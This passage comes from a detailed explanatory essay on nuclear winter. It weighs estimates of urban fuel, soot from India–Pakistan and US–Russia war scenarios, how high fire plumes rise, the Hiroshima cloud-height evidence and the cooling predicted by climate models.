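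That answers the objection that concrete cities would not burn, but it does not show that they hold 275 kilograms of fuel per square metre. If five-storey buildings with Indian office contents covered half the ground, they would hold about 48 kilograms for each square metre of city. Shops, warehouses, vehicles, roofs and fuel tanks would add to this, and homes may hold more than offices, but together these would have to add a great deal to reach 275 kilograms.

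Better data now exist for the United States. *COMBUST* (Uhl, Cook and colleagues, 2025) maps the combustible mass of buildings, their contents and private cars across the 48 adjoining states in 250-metre squares. It combines building outlines, satellite measurements of height, typical materials for each type of building, and property records of floor area. The total is about 6,900 Tg, or 21 tonnes per person (range 16 to 24), compared with an older figure of 11 tonnes per person. Its co-authors include Toon and the climate scientist Alan Robock, who have both long argued that the danger is serious.

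The old allowance therefore looks too low for the United States as a whole. But doubling the soot estimates to match would be a mistake, because about 16 of the 21 tonnes are materials in single-family houses, which are scarce in the districts that the war scenarios burn. High-rises and skyscrapers account for only about a tenth of a tonne per American. The mass per person is also lower in metropolitan counties (22 tonnes) than outside them (34), contrary to the assumption that fuel per person is the same everywhere. Timber also makes little soot. If the extra ten tonnes were all wood, the fuel per person would nearly double, but the soot would rise by a little under half.

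The most relevant part of the dataset for a masonry city is building contents, which come to only 2.6 tonnes per American, plus 0.4 tonnes for cars. Using 3 tonnes per person instead of 11 in the worked example lowers the result from 5.7 Tg to 1.6 Tg, or somewhat more if the contents are rich in plastic. This test is crude because it leaves out roof beams and window frames, and Indian and American households own different things. Still, COMBUST supports the older fuel figure much better for American suburbs than for the centres of Karachi or Mumbai, which nobody has mapped in a comparable way.

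### Rubble, wind and Nagasaki

Another objection is that a nuclear blast knocks buildings down, and fuel buried under concrete may not burn. Toon and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the blast from a 15-kiloton weapon would destroy reinforced concrete over about 14 percent of the area it sets alight. This is the densest part, so perhaps 20 percent or more of the fuel could end up under rubble. They left the effect out because they lacked data, and gave reasons why it might not matter much. The blast would also burst fuel tanks and expose timber and furniture that walls had shielded, nobody would be able to fight the fires, and accounts of Hiroshima and Hamburg suggest that nearly everything burned. These are fair points, but both cities contained a lot of wood, so they are poor evidence about concrete cities. If a fifth of the fuel were buried and did not burn, the worked example would fall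 to 4.6 Tg. The National Academies list the burning of rubble among the things fire scientists understand poorly.

On the usual account, no true firestorm formed at Nagasaki. If every target burned as little for its yield as Nagasaki did, the 100 weapons would make about 1 Tg. Toon and colleagues attribute this to Nagasaki's hills, and note that Hiroshima is flat and that the weather there had been dry. Many of the largest cities are also flat, so Hiroshima is arguably the better model for them. But it is only one of two cases, and a firestorm needs more than flat ground. Weapons scientists concluded from the wartime fires that it needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres and a wind below about 13 kilometres an hour. The five-storey office district above would barely have enough fuel, but most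 of the Indian and Pakistani targets would have enough if the population rule is right.

In a stronger wind, the researchers expect a conflagration, a fire with a moving front, like the one in Tokyo in 1945. They assume that only half the fuel in the original area burns, but that the fire spreads far enough to double the amount burned, so it produces as much soot as a firestorm. This assumption is convenient, but a river or wide road might stop a fire before it burns that much, and without such a barrier it might burn much more.

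Much of the present dispute is about these points. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict Between India and Pakistan*, compares two groups that studied the same 100-weapon war and reached opposite conclusions about nuclear winter. He points to differences in the fuel and the kind of fire they expected. One group, at Los Alamos, simulated a fire in a thinly populated part of Atlanta with about 11 kilograms of fuel per square metre, a twenty-fifth of the amount in the worked example.

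### Where the 5, 16 to 47 and 150 Tg cases come from

The 5 Tg case is the war with 100 small weapons, with its smoke rounded down from 6.6 Tg. The cases from 16 to 47 Tg come from the 2019 paper, which models a war in 2025 between India and Pakistan, each with 250 warheads. India keeps 100 back in case China joins in. Excluding weapons that fail, battlefield weapons and those aimed at targets in open country, 100 explode over Pakistani cities and 150 over Indian ones. Nobody outside the two governments knows the yields, so the paper uses three possible values.

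The 150 Tg case is older. *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) assumes that the United States and Russia each explode 2,200 warheads of 100 kilotons over populated areas, the largest number that a 2002 treaty would allow each to deploy. The Russian weapons hit the United States, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, India and Pakistan, and the American ones hit Russia and China. The paper estimates a total of 180 Tg of smoke, though climate modellers generally use 150.

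| Soot (Tg) | War | Explosions over cities | Yield of each (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan, arsenals of the 2000s | 100 | 15 |
| 16 | India and Pakistan, 2025 | 250 | 15 |
| 27 | India and Pakistan, 2025 | 250 | 50 |
| 37 | India and Pakistan, 2025 | 250 | 100 |
| 47 | India and Pakistan, upper limit | apparently 500 | 100 |
| 150 | United States and Russia, with attacks on seven other countries | 4,400 | 100 |

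The amount of soot grows much more slowly than the explosive power. Raising a weapon's yield from 15 to 100 kilotons multiplies the burned area by almost seven but the soot by only 2.3, because the larger fires reach into thinly populated suburbs. Each extra weapon also adds less soot once the biggest cities have burned. In an attack on Russia with 2,000 weapons, the first 547 would make half the soot. By the same method of estimation, one American submarine with 144 warheads could produce about 23 Tg of soot from Chinese cities, or almost 10 Tg from Russian ones.

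The size of nuclear arsenals in 2026 is partly guesswork because no treaty obliges most nuclear states to declare their warheads. In 2019 Toon and colleagues put the world total at about 13,900, with 93 percent held by the United States and Russia. They estimated that India and Pakistan had up to 150 each and expected them to have 200 to 250 each by 2025. Their war scenario uses the top of that forecast. The largest case proposed by the National Academies uses 2,000 warheads, based on stockpile estimates available in 2025. That is less than half the number used in the 150 Tg case. The committee also judged that a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. Half the warheads would still make well over half the soot if they fell on the most crowded places, because the first few hundred explosions over cities do so much of the damage.

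### Cities or missile silos

That proviso matters more than the number of warheads. The land around a typical missile silo holds 0.3 to 5.5 kilograms of vegetation per square metre, while the centre of a large city holds 120 kilograms or more of combustible material. Grass also makes less soot per kilogram burned than plastic or oil.

But "military targets" covers far more than silos. In the late 1980s Brian Bush, Richard Small and colleagues studied a hypothetical Soviet attack on 3,030 American bases, harbours, refineries and fuel depots. The attack excluded silos and did not target cities as such, yet it burned half the country's urban area. Toon and colleagues estimate that this would have produced about 21 Tg of soot, not far below the 28 Tg they calculated for 1,000 smaller weapons aimed at American population centres.

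The same study is also the best evidence for the objection about overlapping targets. Its 3,030 targets lay so close together that they amounted to only 348 separate burned areas. The 180 Tg calculation assumes no overlap, because it spaces its explosions 15.5 kilometres apart. Toon and colleagues can fairly answer that the overlap came from the excess of weapons in the 1980s, and that what counts is the area burned, however many warheads it takes. That answer defends the formula, but it doesn't show that a war with 4,400 explosions spaced that far apart is likely.

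In 2019 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated the smoke from a war between the United States and Russia, based on what each side would probably target. Rodriguez expected a first strike by either country to use 1,100 to 1,300 weapons against the other's nuclear forces, and put the chance of attacks on cities at 7 to 81 percent for Russia and 5 to 59 percent for the United States. Rodriguez expected most such attacks to use fewer than about 20 weapons, with some chance of escalation to hundreds. The resulting estimate was 31 Tg of smoke, with a 90 percent range of 14 to 68 Tg and about an 11 percent chance of more than 50 Tg.

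Rodriguez's estimate of 31 is lower than 150 because fewer cities burn and the war involves only Russia, the United States and the United States' NATO allies, without China, India, Pakistan and Japan. Rodriguez took the soot per city from the 2007 paper, so if those figures are too high, 31 is too high as well.

Rodriguez's central figure of 31 Tg is also an average over very different wars, and perhaps none of them would produce that amount. In Rodriguez's model, strikes on nuclear forces alone produce about 9 Tg, much of it from Washington, Moscow and bases near other towns. If both sides also attacked cities, that would add about 70 Tg. Someone who thinks a large nuclear war would almost certainly spread to cities should therefore expect more than double the central figure, even with the same assumptions about fire.

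## Would the smoke rise high enough to last?

Soot cools the planet for years only if it gets above the rain. The researchers who modelled the climate after the 5 Tg war assumed a starting height for the soot rather than calculating whether it would rise that far. In their 2014 study, Michael Mills and colleagues started the soot between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up. Hess says they chose this range to match earlier simulations of the smoke over Hamburg in 1943 and over a forest fire at Chisholm, in Canada, in 2001.

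Over India and Pakistan the stratosphere begins 16 to 19 kilometres up, so even this soot starts below it. In the model, 60 to 70 percent of the soot self-lofts into the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. For a nuclear winter, the fire therefore has to carry the smoke to about 9 kilometres, and sunlight has to lift it the rest of the way before rain brings it down.

### How a fire lifts its smoke

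Air heated by a fire expands as it rises, which cools it by about 10 degrees per kilometre. The surrounding air gets colder by only about 6 degrees per kilometre. The plume therefore loses some 4 degrees of its advantage with every kilometre, and it stops when the advantage is gone:

kilometres gained = degrees warmer at the start ÷ 4

In 2022, Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps of the University of California, Berkeley, used this reasoning to calculate how hot a firestorm's plume must be to reach the stratosphere. Dry air has to start nearly 60 degrees warmer than its surroundings to climb from 1 kilometre to a stratosphere that begins at 15 kilometres. Real plumes need to be hotter because they mix with the cold air they pass through, which soon reaches the centre of a narrow plume but leaves a wide one with a warm core. Allowing for this mixing, they estimated that the air must start about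 66 degrees warmer than its surroundings for a fire with a radius of 10 kilometres, and about 300 degrees warmer for one with a radius of 1 kilometre.

City fires do not come close. Their strength depends on how much fuel there is and how fast it goes:

heat per square metre = fuel burned per square metre × energy per kilogram ÷ burning time

Nine kilograms of wood per square metre, at 15 million joules per kilogram, give off a little under 40 kilowatts if they burn in an hour, about as much as nearly forty one-bar electric heaters on every square metre of the city. When Tarshish and Romps simulated fires of 10 to 100 kilowatts per square metre, the air a kilometre up was at most a few tens of degrees warmer than its surroundings. Their most favourable case, a fire of 100 kilowatts per square metre with a radius of 10 kilometres, gave about 32 degrees, half of what it needed. A bigger fire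 does not help much at the start, because it also draws in stronger winds, which cool the air near the ground.

The missing heat comes from water vapour in the surrounding air that the fire draws in. Once the plume has risen and cooled enough, the vapour condenses into droplets and releases heat, which keeps the plume warmer than the air outside it. The same process lifts thunderstorms to the edge of the stratosphere without any heat from a fire.

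Tarshish and Romps tested this with a fire of 40 kilowatts per square metre and a radius of 2 kilometres, in an atmosphere whose stratosphere began at 12 kilometres. In dry air, the smoke collected at about 5 kilometres. With a relative humidity of 70 percent at every height, it rose to 12 kilometres. When they varied the humidity, the smoke reached the edge of the stratosphere at values above 50 percent, stopped in the middle of the troposphere at 40 percent, and rose hardly higher than in dry air at 20 percent or less.

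In these simulations, a dry plume doesn't rise high enough for its smoke to last, but a moist one can. However, the simulations put the tropopause at 12 kilometres, which is low for South Asia, and left out the removal of smoke by rain. The second simplification matters because the condensation that lifts the smoke also makes rain, and scientists have disagreed since the 1980s about how much soot a fire's own rain removes.

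Once the fire's plume stops rising, self-lofting can carry the smoke higher. How well this works depends partly on how black the smoke is. The National Academies note that some nuclear war simulations treat the stratospheric smoke as pure black carbon, which would climb extremely fast. They add that nobody has established how much black carbon the smoke of a bombed city would contain. The starting height matters even more. In a 2023 study of wildfire smoke by Lee and colleagues, which the committee cites, starting height had more influence than anything else on how the smoke rose and how long it lasted in the stratosphere.

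### The Los Alamos simulation

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to calculate the smoke's height rather than assume it. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), they simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke for the same hundred-weapon war. They then put the resulting soot into the climate model that Mills and colleagues had used.

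Their target was a "generic suburb" of Atlanta, a square of 10 by 10 kilometres. According to Hess, they chose it because they had data on its buildings and vegetation and because, as a weapons laboratory, they were reluctant to pick a foreign city. The air was dry and stable, with a surface wind of 2.4 metres per second (about 9 kilometres an hour). They simulated 40 minutes of fire and assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel turned into soot, which is far more than a real fire would make. This gave a total of 3.7 Tg of soot for the hundred fires.

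The bomb's own cloud reached about 13 kilometres within three and a half minutes, a realistic height for a 15-kiloton explosion, but it rose before the city had time to burn, so it carried little soot. The vast majority of the soot from the fire stayed below about 12 kilometres, and most of it was below 9, where rain removed 78 percent within two months. None of the climate simulations produced a nuclear winter.

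Reisner's team also ran the climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed between 9 and 13 kilometres, as the earlier researchers had done, and got roughly the same cooling. So the two groups disagree mainly about what happens to the smoke in the first hours. They largely agree about how the climate responds to soot, and their estimates of the total soot are fairly close, at 3.7 and 5 Tg.

Reisner's group described the conversion of all carbon to soot as an upper bound, and it is one for the amount of soot. But the high soot yield offsets the thin fuel only in the mass of soot and adds no heat to the fire. The simulation in effect combines the soot of a dense city with the fire of a suburb, so it cannot give an upper bound on how high a dense city's smoke would rise.

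Alan Robock, one of the authors of the earlier studies, published a critique with colleagues in 2019. They had four main complaints:

- The fuel came to at most 9 kilograms per square metre by their reckoning, against the 40 that a firestorm needs, and was less than a tenth of that in any of the hundred Indian and Pakistani districts in the scenario.
- The wind was too strong for a firestorm.
- The dry air took away the heat of condensation.
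- Forty minutes was too short, because Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for many hours.

Reisner's group answered the same year in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* They were right about the wind, since 2.4 metres per second is below the usual firestorm limit of 3.6. They defended the length of the simulation by arguing that most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere comes early in a fire. They agreed that no firestorm had formed, but thought one unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres anyway, because concrete buildings dominate there. In the Los Alamos model, rubble keeps oxygen from the middle of the fire, which smoulders inside a ring of flame. They also agreed that condensation needed more research.

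To address the question of fuel, they ran two more simulations, one with 40 kilograms per square metre and one with about 720. Even with the larger load, only about 6 percent of the soot reached the stratosphere during the simulated period. But these simulations left out condensation. If Tarshish and Romps are right, no plausible amount of fuel would get a dry plume into the stratosphere over South Asia, so adding fuel alone cannot show whether the soot from a real fire would get there. The argument about duration is also doubtful for a dense city. A suburb of light houses may burn out quickly, but about three hours after the bomb at Hiroshima, an American aircraft photographed a great column of smoke still rising from the fire.

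### Fuel, speed and humidity

In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory simulated the same war with condensation included. They varied the fuel and the weather, and used a plume model to calculate how high the smoke would rise. When 10 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre, rain soon cleared the soot from the troposphere and the global climate did not change. With 160 kilograms, and a hundred simultaneous fires resembling the great past urban firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface.

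| | How the height was set | Fuel (kg per square metre) | Heat from condensation | Where the soot went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues | Assumed, 9 to 13.5 km | Roughly 100 or more | Implied by the assumed height | 60 to 70% into the stratosphere |
| Los Alamos, 2018 | Simulated | About 10 | Left out | Mostly below 9 km |
| Livermore, light fuel | Simulated | 10 | Included | Rained out of the troposphere |
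| Livermore, heavy fuel | Simulated | 160 | Included | Reached the stratosphere |

The Livermore study supports both sides in part. With a fuel load like that of the Atlanta suburb, the smoke stays low even when condensation helps it rise, so Reisner and colleagues were probably right about their suburb. With the fuel that Robock and colleagues expect in crowded city centres, the smoke rises high enough to last. Moisture was essential with the heavier fuel load, because when the Livermore team switched off the heat of condensation, the height at which the smoke collected fell from about 15 kilometres to 8. The National Academies report that even halving the moisture greatly lowered the plume, as did stronger wind, which mixes in more outside air.

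Tarshish and Romps's plume reached 12 kilometres in moist air from a fire with 9 kilograms of fuel per square metre, while the Livermore smoke from 10 kilograms stayed in the lower troposphere. The difference is probably due in part to how fast the fuel burned. Tarshish and Romps assumed that it burned in about an hour, which gives 40 kilowatts per square metre. The weakest Livermore fire gave off 10 kilowatts per square metre, equivalent to burning 10 kilograms over about four hours. The two groups also used different atmospheres. Predicting plume height from fuel load therefore requires knowing how fast the fuel burns, and fire researchers know little about how fast a bombed concrete city would burn.

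So most of the disagreement comes from the fuel per square metre, the burning time and the humidity. Humidity is the easiest to check, because weather records give it for any city and month, and fuel is the hardest. The five-storey office district considered earlier has 48 kilograms of fuel per square metre, which is between the two Livermore cases. The population rule gives 275 kilograms, well above the heavier case.

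### Oil wells and forest fires

There have been some tests of the second lift, by sunlight, in nature and in war. The first came with the Gulf War of 1991. Before the war, Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disturb the climate and harvests of southern Asia. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells, and the smoke turned day into night in parts of the Gulf. But little of it rose above the lower few kilometres of the atmosphere, and there was no widespread cooling in Asia. Sagan later admitted his mistake in his book *The Demon-Haunted World*.

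Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who flew through the smoke that spring, found about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. The smoke was thinner in soot and less black than people had expected, and it did not stay in the air for long. Sagan had expected self-lofting to make up for the low start, but it did not, which counts against the idea that dark smoke will climb into the stratosphere from wherever it starts. This is weaker evidence about firestorms, because the wells were separate fires scattered over the desert and burning for months, so they never merged into one column as the fires of a city might. At 3,400 tonnes a day, they would also have needed more than four years to make 5 Tg.

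In August 2017 forest fires in British Columbia gave the opposite result. They set off pyrocumulonimbus clouds, thunderstorms that grow out of a fire's own plume, and these carried the smoke to about 12 kilometres. Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating* reports that the smoke then rose to about 23 kilometres within two months, and that satellites tracked it for eight months. According to CIRES, an environmental research institute at the University of Colorado, scientists had predicted in the 1980s that smoke could rise this way but had never seen it happen before. Toon and Robock helped write the study. Robock told Stone (2019), a reporter for *National Geographic*, that their models had already shown smoke in the lower stratosphere heating up and rising.

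The evidence from Kuwait and British Columbia is fairly consistent. In Kuwait, the oil smoke started low and came down. In British Columbia, thunderstorms had already lifted the forest smoke, and it kept rising even though forest smoke usually contains only a few percent black carbon. Self-lofting is real, and few people now dispute it, but there is still disagreement about whether a burning city would lift its smoke as high as those thunderstorms did.

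The Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 give a rough measure of how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies combined satellite estimates and found that the fires emitted 7.5 ± 5 Tg of particles, of which about 1.1 ± 0.9 Tg reached the stratosphere. They put the share at about 28 percent, with an uncertainty nearly as large. (Dividing the central figures gives only 15 percent. The average over the whole range is higher because the cases with small emissions raise it.) Either share is far below the 60 to 70 percent in the simulation by Mills and colleagues. But the Australian total includes many fires that didn't produce thunderstorms, and the share for the worst days would probably be higher.

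Researchers disagree about whether wildfires are a good guide to burning cities. Robock and colleagues cited the 2017 smoke as evidence that condensation lofts soot. Reisner's group replied that wildfires that create thunderstorms are exceptional, and they are indeed rare. In NASA's *Chasing Fire Clouds in Utah* (2026), researchers say that about 70 such clouds form worldwide each year and that only a small fraction of fires produce them. But those few fires may supply up to a quarter of the black carbon and organic particles in the lower stratosphere.

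A nuclear fire would differ from a typical wildfire in ways that help the smoke rise. A wildfire burns along a front, whereas a bomb lights a whole area at once. Smoke from a compact fire rises higher than smoke from a line of fire with the same area, because less cold air mixes into the core. A city centre can also hold ten times as much fuel as a dense forest. However, the wildfires that send smoke into the stratosphere do so when the weather is right, and an attack might come on any day of the year.

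Recent research has mostly strengthened the case that moisture helps smoke rise. Livermore scientists built fire thunderstorms into a global model and reproduced the timing, height and strength of the clouds over California's Creek Fire of 2020. The model needed satellite data on the fire, a calculation of the plume's rise, and the lifting of moist air from near the ground. Removing or simplifying any one of these greatly weakened the storm or kept it from forming, according to the Department of Energy's *Modeling Storm Clouds Caused by Extreme Wildfires* (2026). The same method worked for the Dixie Fire of 2021, which burned under very different conditions.

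*High-resolution simulations unravel intensification mechanisms of pyrocumulonimbus clouds* (2025) describes a more detailed simulation of such a plume. In light winds, the plume rose straight up at as much as 60 metres per second (over 200 kilometres an hour) and spread into an anvil shape at the top.

Aircraft are now collecting samples to check such models. On August 3, 2026, during a NASA campaign called INSPYRE, a research plane flew through smoke from the Widemouth 2 fire in Utah at about 12 kilometres. The fire had produced one of its thunderstorms before dawn, without the daytime heating that normally helps these storms grow. According to NASA, unstable air and enough water vapour may have made up for it. Scientists on the project still cannot forecast these storms accurately, even for forest fires, which they can observe every summer.

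### "CLOUD GONE"

Only one nuclear firestorm has ever occurred, at Hiroshima, and for eighty years nobody knew well how high its smoke rose. *The clouds of Hiroshima* (Wellerstein, 2026) describes how few photographs were taken by the American crews, who were there to bomb the city rather than document the bombing. Estimates of the smoke's height from photographs depended on several uncertain assumptions.

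In 2026 Romps and colleagues found a way to estimate the height of the Hiroshima cloud without a photograph. They used the log of the *Enola Gay*, the plane that dropped the bomb (Starr, 2026, *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail*). At 10.52 Tinian time, 97 minutes after the explosion, the navigator Theodore Van Kirk wrote "CLOUD GONE". The plane was then 750 to 764 kilometres from Hiroshima, on its way back to its base on the island of Tinian, and about 7,440 metres up.

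According to an army memorandum from the same day, the crew lost sight of the cloud because of haze, "not curvature of the Earth". If so, the top of the cloud was still above the horizon from 750 kilometres away, so it must have been extremely tall.

A rough calculation shows how tall. With the Earth's radius at 6,371 kilometres,

distance to the horizon = √(2 × Earth's radius × height of the plane)

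which puts the plane's horizon about 308 kilometres away. Hiroshima lay some 449 kilometres beyond that, where the ground has curved down out of sight. Only something tall enough can stick up into view:

lowest visible height = (distance beyond the horizon)² ÷ (2 × Earth's radius)

This gives nearly 16 kilometres. But air is denser lower down, which bends light slightly towards the ground and lets people see a little past the geometrical horizon. A common rule of thumb corrects for this by treating the Earth as a sixth larger than it is, which lowers the answer to about 12 kilometres. Because the correction is so large, Romps and colleagues needed the air temperature and pressure that morning, which they took from three reconstructions of the historical weather. They then ran 100,000 simulations to allow for errors in the plane's position, its altitude and the state of the atmosphere, and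 found with 95 percent confidence that the plume reached at least 11.3 kilometres.

The estimate depends less on the remark about haze than it might seem. If the crew were wrong and the cloud did sink below the horizon, its top would have been at about the calculated height when it disappeared. A late entry in the log would matter more. If the cloud had dropped below the horizon ten minutes before Van Kirk wrote it down, the plane would have been nearly 80 kilometres closer at the time, and the minimum height would fall by about 4 kilometres.

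Another objection is that the crew saw the remains of the mushroom cloud, which would also have risen to between 10 and 13 kilometres, with or without a fire below it. But by then that cloud had been thinning and drifting for an hour and a half, while the burning city was still feeding the smoke column. The column is more likely to have stayed visible from so far away, though two words in a log are not enough to prove it.

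Romps and colleagues conclude that the fire "lofted soot well into the upper troposphere". At Hiroshima's latitude in August, the stratosphere probably began several kilometres above 11.3 km, so the finding alone does not show that any soot reached it. The 11.3 km figure is a minimum, and the cloud may have risen higher. The cloud the crew saw would have contained a lot of condensed water, so its height does not show how much soot there was or where in the column most of it ended up.

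Even so, 11.3 kilometres is in the middle of the range that Mills and colleagues assumed. From there, sunlight could heat the soot and lift it higher, as in 2017, unless rain removed it first. The height also fits the idea that moisture provides most of the lift. A dry plume from a fire with a radius of 2 kilometres would have had to start about 70 degrees warmer than its surroundings to get that high, according to Tarshish and Romps's mixing formula. The estimate they cite for the heat of the Hiroshima fire, 20 kilowatts per square metre, suggests an excess of less than 20 degrees. Japan's humid August air most likely supplied the rest of the lift.

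The finding makes it hard to argue that a firestorm from a 15-kiloton bomb cannot send smoke above 9 kilometres. It does not refute the Los Alamos simulation of Atlanta, because Hiroshima, with its closely packed wooden houses, had perhaps ten times as much fuel per square metre. Reisner and colleagues can still argue that Karachi or Mumbai would burn more like the Atlanta suburb they simulated than like Hiroshima.

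## How much would the climate cool?

The climate models used since 2007 start with soot already high in the air, so their results hold only if fires would lift that much soot that high. If fires would lift only half as much, the forecast for half as much soot applies.

### A rough sum

The optical depth formula gives a first answer. Imagine the soot as an even layer over the whole planet, which has a surface of 510 trillion square metres. Then

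optical depth = grams of soot per square metre × square metres of light blocked per gram

The 5 Tg of soot from the small war between India and Pakistan is 5 trillion grams, or about a hundredth of a gram for each square metre of the Earth's surface. If each gram absorbs the light falling on 10 square metres (a round figure for illustration), the optical depth is about 0.1, and 91 percent of the sunlight from directly overhead gets through.

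| Soot (Tg) | Grams per square metre | Optical depth | Share of an overhead beam that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 47 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 40% |
| 150 | 0.29 | 2.9 | 5% |

Even the largest case comes to less than a third of a gram per square metre, roughly the weight of a dozen grains of rice.

For that case the calculation overstates the darkness, mainly because 10 square metres per gram is too high for absorption alone. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) modelled soot that blocks nearly 10 square metres per gram in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, but only about 5.5 of that is absorption. The rest is scattering, which darkens the ground much less. At 5.5, the 150 Tg layer lets through 20 percent of the beam instead of 5. Real soot would also spread unevenly, which would let more light through overall, because the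 thin patches would add more light than the thick ones removed. Particles also clump together, which changes how much light they block and how fast they fall, and the layer thins over the years.

Coupe and colleagues compared two climate models, each starting with 150 Tg of soot. In both, sunlight at the ground was 30 to 40 percent of normal for the first six months, which is very dark but well above the few percent in the TTAPS study. The sum is closer to the model's result for the small war. In one simulation, early rain left 3.6 Tg of the original 5 Tg. The sum gives a 7 percent loss of light for that amount, and the model gave 8 percent.

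### From darkness to cold

Calculating how much the loss of sunlight would cool the climate requires a model with winds and oceans. The TTAPS model, a single column of air, had neither. Several later models of the 1980s had winds, but their atmospheres stopped at 20 to 32 kilometres and their runs covered only a few weeks, so researchers could not tell how high the soot would rise or what the second summer would be like.

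The two models behind most recent results divide the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and calculate, step by step, how air, heat, moisture and soot move between them. ModelE, from NASA, has 23 layers and reaches 80 kilometres. WACCM4, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, has 66 layers and reaches 140 kilometres. Both include an ocean with currents and sea ice.

The extra height matters because of self-lofting, in which sunlight heats soot and makes it rise. In WACCM4, soot from the 5 Tg war rose to between 50 and 60 kilometres within a month, and some from the 150 Tg war reached about 80 kilometres. Soot that high takes years to come down. It also slows its own removal by heating the stratosphere and cooling the surface, which weakens the slow circulation that would bring it down. In the 5 Tg war, the tropical updraughts slowed by more than half.

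The models also show why the sea stays cold for so long. Its top 2.5 metres can hold as much heat as all the air above, so once the upper ocean has cooled, it needs a very large amount of heat to warm up again. In the 5 Tg simulation, the sea was more than half a degree colder down to 100 metres for 12 years. Sea ice also spread, and ice reflects sunlight that open water would absorb.

### The simulations since 2007

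*Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) used the climate model ModelE to simulate 5 Tg of soot over the Indian subcontinent. A companion paper, *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007), simulated 50 Tg and 150 Tg of soot spread over Russia and the contiguous United States during one week in May, and followed each case for ten years.

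Seven years later, in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, Mills, Toon and colleagues simulated the 5 Tg war again in WACCM4. They ran it three times from different ocean states and compared the results with three runs without soot, each lasting 26 years. Coupe and colleagues then ran the 150 Tg case in WACCM4 with the same places and dates as in ModelE, but allowed the particles to stick together and grow.

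In the table, the removal time is how long the soot takes to shrink to 37 percent of the amount left after any early rain. The cooling and rainfall figures are global averages.

| Study | Model | Soot (Tg) | Removal time (years) | Peak cooling (°C) | Largest loss of rain and snow | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues, regional war | ModelE | 5 | 6 | 1.25 | 9% | Over 0.5°C colder for a decade |
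| Mills and colleagues | WACCM4 | 5 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 9% | More than 25 years |
| Robock and colleagues, medium case | ModelE | 50 | 5.5 | Roughly 4 | About 23% | More than 10 years |
| Robock and colleagues, large case | ModelE | 150 | 4.6 | About 9 | 45 to 47% | Still 4°C colder after 10 years |
| Coupe and colleagues | WACCM4 | 150 | 3.5 | About 9 | 58% | 0.5 to 1°C colder for up to 15 years |

The ModelE rows can't be joined in a single curve, because the modellers assumed different smoke for the smallest war. For the 5 Tg war they used pure soot, with an absorption cross-section of 6.2 square metres per gram. For the two larger wars they used a mixture of soot, other smoke and dust, with a cross-section of only 2 square metres per gram. A war that made 47 Tg of pure soot would therefore probably cool the Earth more than the 50 Tg row indicates. Between the two larger wars, three times as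 much of the same mixture had only about twice the effect.

### The small war

The global average cooling of 1.6 degrees includes larger changes on land. In the Mills simulation, most of North America, Europe and Asia had winters 2.5 to 6 degrees colder than normal and summers 1 to 4 degrees colder, averaged over five years. Rainfall fell by 6 percent worldwide in that period, and by 20 to 80 percent across the Asian monsoon region.

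The models give fairly similar results for the worst year but differ much more on how long the cold would last. In ModelE the temperature began to recover after about three years. In WACCM4 it kept falling until the fifth year, and after ten years the Earth was still 1.1 degrees colder than normal. The remaining soot was still blocking about as much sunlight as Pinatubo's 1991 eruption did at its peak. A third model, SOCOL3, which Andrea Stenke and colleagues used in 2013, gave a similar peak but a soot removal time of only 4 to 4.6 years. Its ocean was just 50 metres deep, so it also warmed up again too easily.

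Cooling that lasts more than 25 years is probably near the upper end of the range for 5 Tg of soot, because Mills and colleagues assumed that all the particles stay at one small size, and small particles fall slowly.

### The large war in two models

With 150 Tg, the two models agreed closely for the first 18 months. After one year, temperatures in both were more than 9 degrees below normal, compared with about 5 degrees at the depth of the last ice age. In both, much of the Northern Hemisphere was below freezing in midsummer. In the second summer of the WACCM4 run, average temperatures were below freezing as far south as northern Texas. In Iowa, the nightly minimum rose above freezing only once in two years.

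This cooling is closer to the 1983 TTAPS forecast than to the 1986 "nuclear autumn" estimate, largely because the soot starts higher in the atmosphere and stays there for years.

The close match in temperature is partly luck. The soot in WACCM4 blocked more sunlight, but the model's surface cooled less for each unit of sunlight lost, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. Robock worked on both studies, and by design they used the same amount of soot, starting height and date. So the comparison tests only how the climate responds to a given amount of soot.

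The models' results differ in the later years. In WACCM4, the soot particles grew to more than ten times the fixed size used in ModelE and began to fall out quickly after the second year. Ten years after the war, 19 Tg of soot remained in the air in ModelE, compared with less than 2 Tg in WACCM4. WACCM4 was 1 to 2 degrees colder from the second year to the fifth, the two models were equally cold in the sixth, and after that WACCM4 warmed faster. Rainfall also dropped more in WACCM4, and the Asian summer monsoon failed for at least seven years.

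The Arctic was warmer than usual in the first two winters, though still below freezing, because winds brought in mild air from the Atlantic. *A Large, Sustained El Niño-Like Response To Nuclear Conflict*, which is based on six runs of WACCM4 with between 5 and 150 Tg, reports that a global war would probably shift the tropical Pacific towards El Niño conditions for nearly seven years. In an El Niño, warm water and rain move east, away from Indonesia and towards South America.

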